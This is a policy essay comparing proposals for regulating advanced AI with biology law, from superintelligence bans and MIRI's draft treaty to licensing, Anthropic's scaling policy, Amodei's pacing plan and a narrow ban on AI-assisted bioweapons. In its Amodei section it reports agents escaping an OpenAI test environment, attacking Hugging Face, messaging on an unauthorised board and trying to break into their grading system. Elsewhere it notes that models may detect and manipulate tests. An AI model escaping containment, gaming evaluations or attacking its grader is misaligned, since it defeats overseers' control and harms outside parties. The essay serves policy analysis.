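The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons permanently, while signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition that governments could eventually lift. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, gives two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The closest parallel in biology is the temporary pause that the US began in 2014 on funding for some gain-of-function research.

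The signatories disagree about what the text means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The actor Stephen Fry's stated reason for signing was that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never reach the required consensus, so his reason supports a permanent ban rather than the conditional one he signed.

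A permanent ban is simpler than a conditional one, which requires somebody to decide when the science is good enough. The Statement doesn't name anyone to do this. But a conditional ban would give companies a reason to pay for research on control, since they could profit from it if the ban ended. A permanent ban would remove most of that incentive.

MIRI's proposals combine the two approaches. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, has no end date, but the treaty's members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in aligning AI with human aims, researchers agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially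 but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for one that lasts decades.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, instead wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to control superintelligence by then. Miotti rejects slowing down for a similar reason, arguing that it would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction.

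### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research too

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power its developers use to train it and how efficiently their algorithms use that power. If the law limits only computing power, developers can still build more capable models by improving their algorithms.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold in California's law, would take only about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A government that wanted to prevent people from building such models would have to keep lowering its limit and eventually police home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor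 of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computing power than today's models do.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they guess that this one would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies, as with people who try to enrich uranium in a garage.

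The draft treaty turns this into a list of restricted research. It covers:

- better or more efficient methods for creating and running frontier models
- training methods that spread the work across many sites or suit home computers
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways of making them

An international agency would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, each took at least four times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using existing models, and the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and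 self-driving cars.

The ban thus extends from a machine that does not yet exist to a large part of AI research. It could cover a student's method for halving the cost of training frontier models, even if the student only wanted to make AI cheaper for hospitals. The treaty defines superintelligence narrowly, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

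A ban on privately funded superintelligence research and its publication would go further than US biology rules, which leave privately funded gain-of-function research legal and let scientists publish work on select agents. The closest precedent is US nuclear law, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb.

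The wider ban would also stop much of the work that makes AI cheaper and better, which makes it harder to keep the promise that the rest of AI can continue. Miotti, who wants other AI development to go on, can make that promise more easily. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a ban without research limits would become harder to enforce every year. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict a fairly small number of researchers now so that governments do not have to inspect everyone's computers later.

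### Whether a ban would give governments too much power

Ball argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments, which he considers dangerous in itself. His nightmare is a society in which a few people control the technology and most others have little say over their own lives.

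In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that government bans on chemical weapons and limits on nuclear ones have not led to totalitarianism. The treaty they propose would forbid governments, too, from building superintelligence. They add that training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that inspectors could, for now, leave ordinary people alone.

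Scher and colleagues are more willing to admit that a repressive government could misuse the powers they propose, which include monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They want international oversight and narrow legal limits on those powers. But they think the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, ten people or fewer might end up in charge of the world's most powerful technology.

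Applying the ban to governments answers Ball's worry about a monopoly, but only while the ban lasts. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI, which sounds a lot like Ball's cartel. The treaty would also give states more power than the comparison with other regulated technologies suggests. As a last resort, they could sabotage or destroy computing facilities in other countries, including countries that had never signed.

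### Whether the conditions could ever be met

A reader of the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Ball raised a related objection to banning superintelligence until it is proven safe, because he could not see how the research needed to prove it could go ahead. He told other commentators that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had called for a permanent ban.

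The conditions are less strict than he makes them sound. The signatories ask for broad consensus, not proof or unanimity. The blogger, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would accept reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark points out that nuclear regulators already work this way, requiring a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is low enough before building a reactor. In the institute's poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, so the scientists' agreement might be enough to win the support of many of them.

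That agreement will be hard to reach, though, partly for a reason that the ban's own supporters give. Engineers can test a reactor's parts and understand the physics that connects them. Researchers could likewise study weaker AI systems during a ban, and MIRI's draft treaty leaves room for safety tests. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of control to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, good results from weaker systems would not show that superintelligence can be controlled, and the most informative experiment would require building a system that the ban prohibits.

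Supporters can reply that this is a reason to keep the ban, because nobody should build a system that could kill everyone if there is no safe way to test it. That is a fair answer if the claims about control and irreversibility are true. But a conditional ban could then last indefinitely, so a legislature considering one should weigh the loss of decades of medical and scientific benefits, as it would for a permanent ban.

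## The case for licensing and containment, as with dangerous pathogens

A legislature may be reluctant to pass a ban that might never end. Some people who fear advanced AI look instead to the parts of biology law that allow dangerous work under supervision. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, made an early version of this case in 2023 in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*. The title suggests the weapons treaty, but most of the argument concerns ordinary biotechnology.

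Javorsky thinks the public met nuclear technology in the wrong order, first through the bomb and later through the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. As a result, few countries now want nuclear power, even though it kills far fewer people than oil. Biology went better. The superpowers gave up biological weapons, regulators set strict standards for anything that might hurt people, and companies still produced an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 faster than anyone had made a vaccine before. Javorsky concludes that early rules protect an industry from the backlash that follows a catastrophe.

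The only biological rule Javorsky names is the Biological Weapons Convention. The essay otherwise credits "a system of prohibitions, regulations, ethics, and norms", without saying whether an AI company should register like an anthrax laboratory, submit experiments for review or prove that its product is safe. Its one immediate request was a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. Governments also required licences for civilian nuclear reactors from early on, so Javorsky's nuclear example of failure had a strict permission system too.

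### Dual-use review for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, two researchers at the French centre CEA-Saclay, were more specific. They started from the US list of seven experimental effects that mark dual-use research of concern (DURC), and worked out what each might mean for a language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, arrived at roughly these pairs:

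| Effect of a biological experiment | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation or improves cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces watermarks, fact-checking and content moderation |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Behaves in ways that developers cannot predict, detect or reliably control |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code and generates errors faster than people can catch them |
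| Infects new hosts | Becomes cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Leaves people dependent on AI text and less trusting of information |
| Creates a new agent or revives an old one | Develops unplanned abilities that cause new kinds of harm |

The left-hand column helps a reviewer sort projects, because one flu experiment may make the virus spread more easily while another does not. The right-hand column mostly describes language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole belongs under DURC. But a reviewer cannot use so broad a category to decide which project to stop. Reviewers would need a version based on the likely results of a particular training run, such as a model that can hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

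They did not want to stop much, and thought the "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) label implies no prohibition and might lead only to voluntary commitments. They recommended testing models for deliberate abuse, having independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publishing the results. They also wanted hidden watermarks in AI text and clear rules for dividing responsibility among those who build, adapt and use a model.

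Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Under US guidelines, biologists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard few could apply in the lab. Heavy paperwork could also shut out small research teams and discourage open publication. Their most serious worry is that DURC review works because biologists depend on government grants, while most leading AI developers do not. To review those companies' research, a government would need a law that also covers privately funded work.

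### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic borrowed from the containment system used in biology laboratories, which has four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. A laboratory must have stronger containment in place before it handles a more dangerous microbe.

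In September 2023 Anthropic applied this idea to models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules. It put chess programs at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) and the chatbots of the day at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) describes ASL-3 security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters, and deployment measures, such as software that screens questions and answers in real time, to stop customers from misusing it. The old policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

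Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but for its industry-wide recommendations it abandons the ladder of levels. It says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards more capable models will need. Developers should instead make "a strong argument" for safety whenever a model reaches one of four thresholds:

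- It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It could help expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19.
- People rely on it so heavily that it could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely.
- It could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including those that build AI.

The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, but not to meeting the industry-wide standard if competitors ignore it. The company reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Critics saw this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its unilateral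 commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though this does not commit it to pausing.

The government sets the rules for every laboratory registered to handle anthrax, so a laboratory cannot relax its precautions because a rival is careless. Anthropic wrote its own rules and could change them when competition made them a disadvantage. That is a good argument for putting such rules into law. The company partly makes this argument itself, saying that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

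The policy's history also suggests that such a law would be hard to apply. A biologist can look up the recommended precautions for a known microbe, but a developer has to infer a model's abilities from tests. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The new policy adds that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A regulator would have the same difficulties, and probably less access to the model.

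### Tegmark and Ball on proof before release

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark set out to defend a ban on superintelligence. Ball pointed out that within minutes Tegmark was describing a licence.

Tegmark called such licensing an "FDA for AI". Society would decide which harms it won't accept, and a company would have to show, with numbers where possible, that its system was unlikely to cause them. Experts with no financial stake would weigh the risks against the benefits. He thinks such a law need not define superintelligence. The developer of a modest system might have to show that it won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, while the developer of a very powerful one would also have to show that it could keep the system under control.

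His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a law against medicines that deform babies' limbs would be foolish, because the next bad drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead ask the company to find and measure every side effect. The history supports his argument, because around 1960 the FDA refused to approve thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence, and the United States escaped most of the harm.

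Ball doubted that anyone could write the standards. He said aviation regulators ask for many smaller things that engineers can check, such as the right chemistry in the turbine blades and proper risk management at the company that makes them, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that regulators can set the overall target and leave the method to the company, as nuclear regulators do when they require a design expected to melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

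Tegmark's licence would work as a ban until somebody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. He might accept that, but a legislature should know it before choosing a licence because it sounds milder.

Ball also expected the regulator's job to grow, because AI is so general that almost any interest group could find something in it to fear. He imagined a future GPT-7 that is good for the world but displaces some workers. If asked whether it would take over the world, he said, the Supreme Court would vote 9–0 that it wouldn't. But a panel that included union representatives might well block the model if asked whether it might eliminate jobs or be dangerous in some way. Tegmark agreed that this was a real risk and offered to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that their systems won't overthrow the US government. A statute that narrow would answer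 much of Ball's worry about special interests, at least until Congress amended it, but the risk of an overthrow would be no easier to calculate.

They disagreed more deeply about experimentation. Americans usually put a technology to use, let the courts deal with the harm it does, and write standards once they have experience. Ball wanted to treat AI the same way. He argued that rules written too early lock in mistakes. The FDA's large trials, for example, measure how a drug works on average, but researchers now know that one patient's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need its own treatment. The system is hard to change because an industry has grown up around the trials.

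Tegmark asked whether Ball would therefore close the FDA. Ball said he would not, though he wanted deep reform, and Tegmark took this as agreement that some products need approval in advance. Tegmark added that approval rules can encourage invention. He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety, whereas drug companies spend far more on trials and safety because the first company to win approval earns a fortune. Ball expected standards for AI to develop over the next decade or longer, but Tegmark feared that superintelligence might arrive before they did.

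Tegmark also compared AI that improves itself to gain-of-function research. He said the government had clamped down on risky virus experiments but had no binding rules for "digital gain-of-function research". Ball replied that software is very hard to regulate, so governments should concentrate on physical bottlenecks, such as high-security laboratories and companies that make DNA to order. These controls work well against someone who uses AI to design a virus, because that person still has to make it, but they offer little protection from an AI system that does damage through computer networks.

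Ball said that the United States would be at a serious disadvantage if it held itself back while other countries did not. Tegmark answered that there are two races, one to build powerful tools that people can control, which he wants America to win, and one to release an uncontrollable system, which he calls a "suicide race". This distinction helps less when a company cannot tell which race it is in, because the same model may be both a useful tool and a step towards something uncontrollable. Ball was less worried about China than about a few people controlling the technology, which he thinks either licensing or a ban would make more likely.

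Much of the dispute is over how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90 percent if companies could legally release superintelligence with no safety approval. A new regulator with wide powers looks hard to justify at Ball's figure, while almost any regulator would be worth having at Tegmark's. But they disagree less about policy than about the odds, since Ball said he might support asking companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

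Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, and that a company with such a model would call the government instead. Tegmark replied that thalidomide's makers would not have sold the drug either if they had known the harm it would cause.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In July 2026 an OpenAI test went wrong in a way that neither an honest company nor a pre-release check would necessarily have prevented. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that about 1,200 AI agents, nearly all running an unreleased model, escaped the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system grading them.

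Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But this system got out before it had any customers, whereas FDA-style approval protects the people who will take a drug. The closer biological comparison is a laboratory leak, which governments try to prevent by registering and inspecting sites and requiring reports of accidents.

The incident helped persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

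**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside experts ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

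Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. In one checkpoint Holland & Knight gives as an example, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass specified safety checks before going further. The companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

To coordinate globally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

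The embedded evaluators come closest to laboratory inspectors, but their access is limited and their independence is in question. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Government officials inspect anthrax laboratories, and the laboratories cannot replace them with friendlier inspectors.

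Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its motive. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow down together could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asks for government mediation or a waiver. A licensing law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a deal with each other.

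Amodei does not want to stop AI development. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that studying them for one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest control problems will appear only in far more capable systems, this extra study would help less than Amodei hopes. Building superintelligence would then still be a gamble, even if developers approached it more slowly.

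On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants legal limits on the speed of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

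A government power to block models would cover more of the work inside the laboratory than the FDA-style regulator Tegmark proposes, but its requirements may be easier to satisfy. Under Tegmark's proposal, a company must persuade the regulator before it can proceed, whereas a government with a power to block must find a reason to use it. When safety tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's own increasingly are, Tegmark's rule keeps the model off the market, while a government that has only a power to block may let it through.

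The American Conservative warns that such rules would create a cartel, since only rich companies could afford to comply. Anthropic had partly anticipated this objection in June. Its proposed rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A new company would be exempt while small, but the rules would apply just as it became a serious rival. The exemption also creates a safety risk, because a small team with an unusually efficient method could build something dangerous without being covered. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, argues instead that slowing down is not enough.

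### Licensing in the United States so far

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a national testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill defines superintelligence and would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, which could include the model's code and parameters. They could not release a model until they had complied, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and misuse by hostile states, then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

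The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers to take part in the testing programme before releasing a model, but not to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after alarming results, unless some other law stopped it. The programme would still be useful because the government would learn what a sensible standard might look like, and Ball says regulators lack that experience.

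The executive branch has moved faster. President Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. An export-control order issued on 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress makes a similar argument.

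Both are right that a company would now be unwise to release a frontier model against the government's wishes. But a drug company knows what kind of evidence the FDA wants and can challenge a refusal in court under a statute written for the purpose. No federal statute tells an AI developer what it must prove, so officials can be strict with one company and lenient with another. Export controls are also a poor tool for containment, because they mainly govern who may receive a technology. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test later that summer, and most of them were running a model the company had not yet offered to anyone.

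## The case for banning only AI's use in making biological weapons

Licensing and a ban on superintelligence would both limit how capable AI may become. A narrower proposal would forbid only the use of AI to make biological weapons, which are already illegal to make. A company could then train a model of any ability without a licence and sell it to drug makers, law firms or schools.

*AI and Arms Control* argues that a ban on all military AI would probably fail because AI has so many civilian uses, but that governments might still agree to prohibit particular uses. Governments have a mixed record with similar agreements on other weapons and tactics. The ban on lasers designed to blind people has worked very well so far, but attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did not last.

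### Amodei's proposal and Lewis's objection

Amodei took the idea to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reports that he asked governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance and an international system for reporting serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Amodei sees the ban as a first step, since he also wants legal limits on the speed of AI development, whereas someone who holds the narrow position would support only the ban.

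Heslop and Keep, in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio*, suggested that the United States and China begin their AI dialogue with chemical and biological weapons, because neither country wants terrorists to have AI that helps build such weapons. A government can want to prevent this without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

The day before Amodei spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged the Council to share best practices instead, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This does not necessarily rule out a ban on one use. A year earlier, Trump had promised to lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with the help of an AI verification system, The Washington Times (2025) reported.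 He might accept an addition to that treaty more readily than a new regulator.

Three weeks before the speech, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis had dismissed earlier calls for such an agreement. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that rival governments reach serious agreements only when they fear the same thing, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He sees no such fear today, since Russia's thinking is unclear and China seems to believe it can manage AI's risks without pausing development. He also thinks the UN has too many members for the talks to succeed, and that China might join them mainly to slow the United States. In past talks on conventional arms, he writes, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

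Others share some of these doubts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that mutual distrust over Covid-19 complicates American and Chinese discussions of AI misuse. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the naval treaty that limited battleships after the First World War. When Japan left the treaty in 1934, the countries that had kept to its limits had planned their fleets around rules Japan no longer followed.

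The battleship example is a stronger argument against limiting AI development than against banning one use of AI. A navy that builds fewer battleships is weaker if its rival cheats. A country that refuses to use AI for biological weapons gives up only what the BWC already forbids, and can keep improving its AI. It might still face a rival with a secret biological weapon, though, and cheating would be hard to detect. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because the equipment that makes beer can also make biological weapons. It would be at least as hard for an inspector to find out what a laboratory had asked its AI as to tell what such equipment was used for.

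Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much. He considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He counts only two small attacks, which overlooks the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the risk of infection may do little to deter people willing to die. Lewis would rather ask how to supplement existing treaties such as the BWC, so he and Amodei disagree partly about where to put a rule.

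### How much AI adds to the danger

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that general-purpose models can supply detailed information relevant to biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. But the report could not determine how much the models raise the actual risk, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

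Companies' assessments had changed quickly. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an academic review in December 2024 found no immediate risk from the models of the time, but four months later OpenAI judged that its models were close to making bioterrorism substantially more likely. However, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI could enable amateurs to develop a weapon, partly because the tests revealed little about the physical obstacles. It still concluded that Anthropic had been largely justified in tightening its safeguards, since the danger was plausible.

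That was in 2025, and models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but it can no longer say this of its current models.

Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that chatbots make expert knowledge available to more people, while specialised biological design tools may extend what experts themselves can do. For example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of 285 designs, 16 worked. The aim was to fight bacteria such as *E. coli*, and bacteriophages do not infect human cells, so the experiment showed that AI can design a working virus, but not that it can design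 one that spreads among people. Researchers can also test hundreds of bacteriophages safely, so a success rate of about 6 percent is acceptable.

AI agents and biological software may be more dangerous together than separately. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an AI agent using biological software may have abilities that go unnoticed when either is tested alone. A rule that covers only chatbots would miss this. RAND researchers still consider the overall risk manageable if governments, scientists and companies put safeguards in place, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

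### Anthropic's five cases

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In every case, the scientists evaded the company's ban on users in certain countries, for example by routing their traffic through the United States. Three cases concerned viruses: mosquito-borne chikungunya, bird flu, and the family that includes smallpox. The other two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, did not accuse them of intending harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

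Anthropic's filters worked best in the first two cases. They blocked a grant application for a military institute's planned research on making chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity. They also kept the bird flu researcher on the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But the platform behind the chikungunya request was serving dozens of life scientists, and its operator regained access within days of being banned. The operator then used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

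The filters let most of the other work through. In the smallpox-family case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research explicitly about weakening a virus. The toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, though one researcher told Claude to describe the substances only vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but this was expert work on new compounds.

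A ban on using AI to make weapons would not clearly have covered any of the five cases. Like the BWC, it would depend on the purpose of the work, which Anthropic could not establish from the conversations. Even an honest scientist may not know that purpose. The company points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, most of whose thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it closed the accounts because the users had evaded its regional restrictions.

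Experts interpret the cases very differently. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, thinks many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Dnews' Greek summary of reporting in *Science*. Wain-Hobson reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said current chatbots have not transformed the threat, though models that specialise in biology might.

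Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from Anthropic's account whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and whether their country has such a programme. He did not find it especially suspicious that the researchers hid their locations, because scientists in a country without access to Claude have an ordinary reason to do so. Wain-Hobson replies that conscientious researchers do not conceal who they are. Concealment is a fair reason to investigate, but it does not show what the research was for.

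Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is among those most worried about AI's use in making biological weapons. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt shared conversations in which chatbots from three leading companies gave information relevant to biological attacks, and that he withheld others as too dangerous. These conversations show that the chatbots' safeguards can fail, but not whether someone without laboratory training could act on the answers.

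### Who decides which research may proceed

Anthropic concluded from the five cases that filters are not enough. A filter cannot detect a scientist's intentions, so it either blocks useful research or lets some dangerous research through. The company therefore wants to reserve its models' most advanced biological abilities for trusted users, whose identity and institution it has checked.

This resembles the registration system for laboratories that hold anthrax, except that a company does the vetting. A rule that began as a ban on one use would then require scientists, rather than AI developers, to get permission.

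Andersen worries that companies such as Anthropic could decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down. He says Claude can refuse even to compare the genomes of two strains of Ebola, which is routine work for a virologist. The scientist is still free to do the work without Claude, but refusals will matter more as laboratories come to depend on AI, especially if the leading companies all refuse the same things.

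Wain-Hobson asks whether Andersen would prefer academics to decide, and complains that academics backed the experiments that made bird flu more transmissible. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London want governments to regulate who can use powerful models for biological research. That seems the best answer to Andersen, because a public rule could give rejected scientists reasons and a right of appeal, which companies don't have to offer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic, instead wants companies to keep publishing real cases and improving their safeguards, and warns that people may be overestimating what current models can do.

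Another approach is to control what models learn. In *Science* in February 2026, researchers proposed restricting only the pathogen data that would most help a model learn what makes a pathogen dangerous, and leaving the rest of biology open. The restriction would take effect before anyone asked a model a question, so companies would not have to guess users' intentions. It would also go beyond the US rules on listed organisms, which do not specifically restrict publication. But it could do little about data that people have already copied, and a capable enough model might work out some of the missing information from what remained.

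### What a ban on use would gain and leave out

The narrow ban has a legal foundation that a ban on superintelligence lacks. The Biological Weapons Convention and US criminal law already forbid making biological weapons, with or without AI. A legislature would not have to define superintelligence or predict when it will arrive. The banned conduct is also clearly wrong, because nobody has a legitimate reason to make a biological weapon.

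The crime already exists, so a law that merely repeated it for AI would add little. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the five users voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. A useful law would fill that gap by requiring AI companies to test their models, refuse certain requests and report suspicious ones. It would have to bind all of them, since the chikungunya platform sent blocked questions elsewhere. Even then, it would work poorly for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the models on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask.

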